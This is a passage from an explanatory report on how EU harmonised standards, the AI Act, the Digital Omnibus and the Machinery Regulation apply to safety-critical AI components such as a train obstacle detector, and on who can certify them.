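5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses cover which legal requirements.
6. From then on, Article 40 of the Act gives systems that follow the standard a presumption of conformity.

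This presumption shifts the burden of proof. A supplier who uses its own method has to show that the method meets the law, but if the supplier follows a harmonised standard, an authority that doubts the product has to show that the product breaks the law. The European Commission states in the 2025 version of its request that the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

The process has been slow. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. To speed up the work, the two bodies allowed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026)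 reports that in October 2026 the Commission also proposed faster procedures for European standards in general, which would give smaller companies more say.

Openness is a concern as well as speed. In November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). The request is reasonable, because a committee text that shifts the burden of proof has much of the practical force of a law.

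### Which rules apply to the train?

The lack of standards also led the European Union to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

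AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The train detector qualifies, but the network that counts passengers does not. A supplier cannot avoid the rules by calling a component a convenience feature if its failure would endanger people.

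But being high-risk does not always bring the Act's requirements with it. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two lists, and trains are in Section B:

| | Section A | Section B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Lifts, pressure equipment, medical devices | Trains, cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery |
| Do the Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply? | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | Not directly; the EU has to build them into the law for each sector |
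| Effect of a harmonised AI standard | Presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers | None under the AI Act itself; machinery has a temporary rule of its own |

Article 15 does not apply to trains, so the supplier of the train detector cannot obtain a certificate of conformity with it. The supplier has to wait for EU railway law to adopt the Act's requirements. Meanwhile, the Omnibus lets member states permit tests of Section B systems in real conditions if they first adopt detailed rules for such tests. This could help a supplier who needs thousands of encounters with obstacles.

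Section A products already on the market before 2 August 2028 are exempt from the Act's requirements until their design changes significantly. A manufacturer that sells its first relief valve with a neural network before that date may therefore keep selling the same model without meeting those requirements. If retraining counts as a significant change, the manufacturer has a reason not to retrain the network even when new data would improve it.

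### Is EN 18286 a harmonised standard?

By October 2026 one European AI standard had a reference in the Official Journal, and the others were still in development.

| Standard | Subject | Status | In the Official Journal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026 | Yes, since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for enquiry in May 2026 | No |
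| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft | No |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft | No |

EN 18286 is now harmonised, and sources disagree about its status mainly because they date from different months. The online catalogue iTeh links the standard to the AI Act and explains that a standard gives a presumption of conformity when the Official Journal cites it. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) claimed this presumption for EN 18286 on 23 July, before the Commission had published the reference. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the legal effect to 14 October, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission announced the reference on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

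CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, but not Article 15, on accuracy and robustness. The first European AI standard with legal effect therefore covers the supplier's organisation. A lift maker who follows it still has to show by other means that a camera recognises people in the doorway.

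This gap also affects who has to assess a product. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer with a high-risk AI system may do so only if harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications also cover all the Act's requirements for the system. EN 18286 covers quality management, so it does not meet this condition.

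### What the Joint Research Centre wants from standards

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), sets out what the standards should contain. They should address risks to people, cover products as well as organisations, span the whole life cycle and apply across sectors. They must also contain requirements clear enough to verify. Documents that contain only guidance, such as TR 5469, cannot give a presumption of conformity, whatever their technical merits.

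The JRC finds existing ISO/IEC work insufficient on several points:

- On risk, it tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI rather than the people whom the AI could harm.
- On data, it does not tie quality measures closely enough to the risks of the particular system. The JRC also wants suppliers to provide evidence that their chosen measures are suitable.
- On newer technology, existing standards do not address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

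It is more positive about transparency and robustness. On transparency, it presents ISO/IEC's planned taxonomy as likely to be a solid foundation. On robustness, European standards can build on techniques that ISO/IEC already describe, so the methods in the ISO/IEC 24029 series could reappear in a harmonised standard.

The passage on accuracy matters most for the train detector. In it, the JRC accepts that a general standard may be unable to prescribe measures and thresholds for every high-risk system, and says the standard should instead require suppliers to show that the thresholds they chose are appropriate. This is sensible, but it means that even an ideal general standard would not set how many people the detector may miss, though it would give an assessor a firm reason to ask the supplier to justify its number.

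### Two definitions of risk

The European committee has responded with a draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft treats risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas the international life cycle standard, ISO/IEC 5338, relies on a definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The draft's scope states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

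The difference can change a supplier's priorities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the detector will be delivered late, costing €2 million, and a 1% chance that it will miss a person, costing €5 million in damages. The expected losses are €1 million and €50,000. A company that measured risk by its financial objectives would deal with the late delivery first. Under the European draft, late delivery is not a risk, and the supplier has to start with the danger of missing a person on the track. A company using the international definition could reach the same result by making safety one of its objectives, but it would not have to.

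The European draft matches IEC 61508 on this point, so an assessor could reuse much of a functional safety hazard analysis. The draft also has clauses on testing, the order in which to choose protective measures, and the risk that remains once those measures are in place.

The draft requires suppliers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. Two suppliers could therefore set different limits for the same detector and both conform. IEC 61508 does not set the tolerable risk either, but once an engineer has derived a safety integrity level (SIL) from it, the standard provides a failure rate and a set of techniques. The draft's scope includes no equivalent step.

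### Machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is the EU law that deals most directly with learned safety functions. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from the French occupational safety body EUROGIP. Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, as well as machines with such systems built in.

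| Category | Example | May the manufacturer assess it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | A learned safety component with self-evolving behaviour | No |
| Annex I, Part B | A conventional light curtain that stops a machine when someone reaches in | Only if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all relevant requirements |
| Not in Annex I | An ordinary conveyor belt | Yes |

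For Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. The body can examine the design and a specimen, check each unit, or approve a quality system that covers the manufacturer's design and production. Third-party assessment can therefore focus on the organisation too, although here it serves to show that particular products conform.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network with fixed weights. On a narrow reading it does not, because the network's behaviour stopped evolving when training ended. A broad reading would cover any behaviour learned from data, because learning from data makes the component hard to assess. The narrow reading fits the words better, but it would exclude most networks that a careful supplier would use, since TR 5469 allows learning in service only where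 the AI cannot affect a safety function.

For a warehouse camera that detects people, the choice of reading makes little difference until harmonised standards on AI appear. Even on the narrow reading, the camera belongs in Part B as a protective device that detects people. Its manufacturer could assess it without a third party only by following standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer therefore needs a third party on either reading.

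The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B so that manufacturers would not have to follow two overlapping laws. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act. For up to 18 months after January 2027, though, notified bodies may have to assess learned safety components against the Regulation's existing safety requirements. Under those requirements, notified bodies still largely decide for themselves what evidence a trained network needs.

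### What a supplier can buy today

Certification bodies already sell several services to AI companies, but these differ greatly in what they show about a product. The best known is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an International Standard for AI management systems. Its scope includes an organisation's AI policy, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits.

Suprema, a South Korean maker of fingerprint and face readers for doors, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2026. The certificate confirms that Suprema's way of managing AI meets the standard, but it doesn't cover how often a reader admits a stranger. Two equally well-managed companies could both hold the certificate while selling readers with error rates of one in a thousand and one in a million.

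An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not settle whether a company has the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with that requirement, so it asked for another standard, EN 18286.

| Service | What the assessor examines | What it would tell a passenger about the train |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the supplier manages AI | Nothing about how well the detector performs |
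| Audit against EN 18286 | The supplier's quality management | The supplier has procedures for tests and corrections |
| IEC 61508 certificate for the brake controller | A conventional component | The controller is fit to apply the brake when it receives a report |
| The certifier's own test mark | A product, against the certifier's checklist | As much as the checklist covers |
| Certificate for the network in a safety function at a stated SIL | The finished network and its evidence | The network misses people rarely enough |

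Only the last of these would answer the passenger's question, and no finished cross-industry standard supplies the requirements for it. ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 may do so once it is complete. Until then, a certifier who wanted to offer such a certificate would have to write and defend the criteria.

### Who is competent to judge?

Such criteria would be useless without an assessor who could apply them. Accreditation is meant to confirm an assessor's competence, but only for a stated kind of work. Experience with relays and conventional software does not qualify someone to judge training data.

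The Omnibus therefore has separate codes for the products and the AI technologies that a notified body is competent to assess. A body assessing a lift whose camera detects people in the doorway would need the codes for lifts and for AI that processes images and video. Other codes cover text, sound and other signals, systems that learn from their environment, and new technologies such as AI agents. Bodies that already assess Section A products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. In the meantime, they may assess AI if an authority has checked their independence and competence.

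These codes are a clear improvement on a general licence for AI, but they do not cover functional safety. The experts who spoke to ExamAI had warned that few people know both AI and functional safety.

Britain has a similar shortage. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies that offer AI assurance, with a combined value added of £1.01 billion in 2024, or about £1.9 million each on average. Relatively few of them are independent third parties. The department thinks the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. That would mean growth of about 30% a year, which is probably faster than assessors can gain experience.

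The roadmap treats the quality of assurance, assessors' skills and their access to information as obstacles. It favours building up the profession, with a code of ethics and a skills framework, before accrediting firms. This order makes sense because an accreditation body can check an assessor's work only against agreed methods, and the methods for learned components are still disputed.

Even a competent assessor can judge only the evidence that the supplier provides. For the train detector, that evidence includes the weights, the filming log, the results of every test and the networks that the supplier rejected. Without the rejected networks, the assessor cannot tell whether the supplier trained one detector or trained fifty and kept the one that happened to score best.

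Some of this evidence may belong to other companies. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. If another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and allow tests, unless it had clearly ruled this out. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching these duties.

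These duties do not apply directly to railways, so the train's supplier would have to put them into its contracts. Components under a free and open-source licence are also exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. If the supplier had started from an open-source network trained on other people's photographs, nobody would have to show the assessor those photographs. The assessor would then depend even more on tests of the finished detector.
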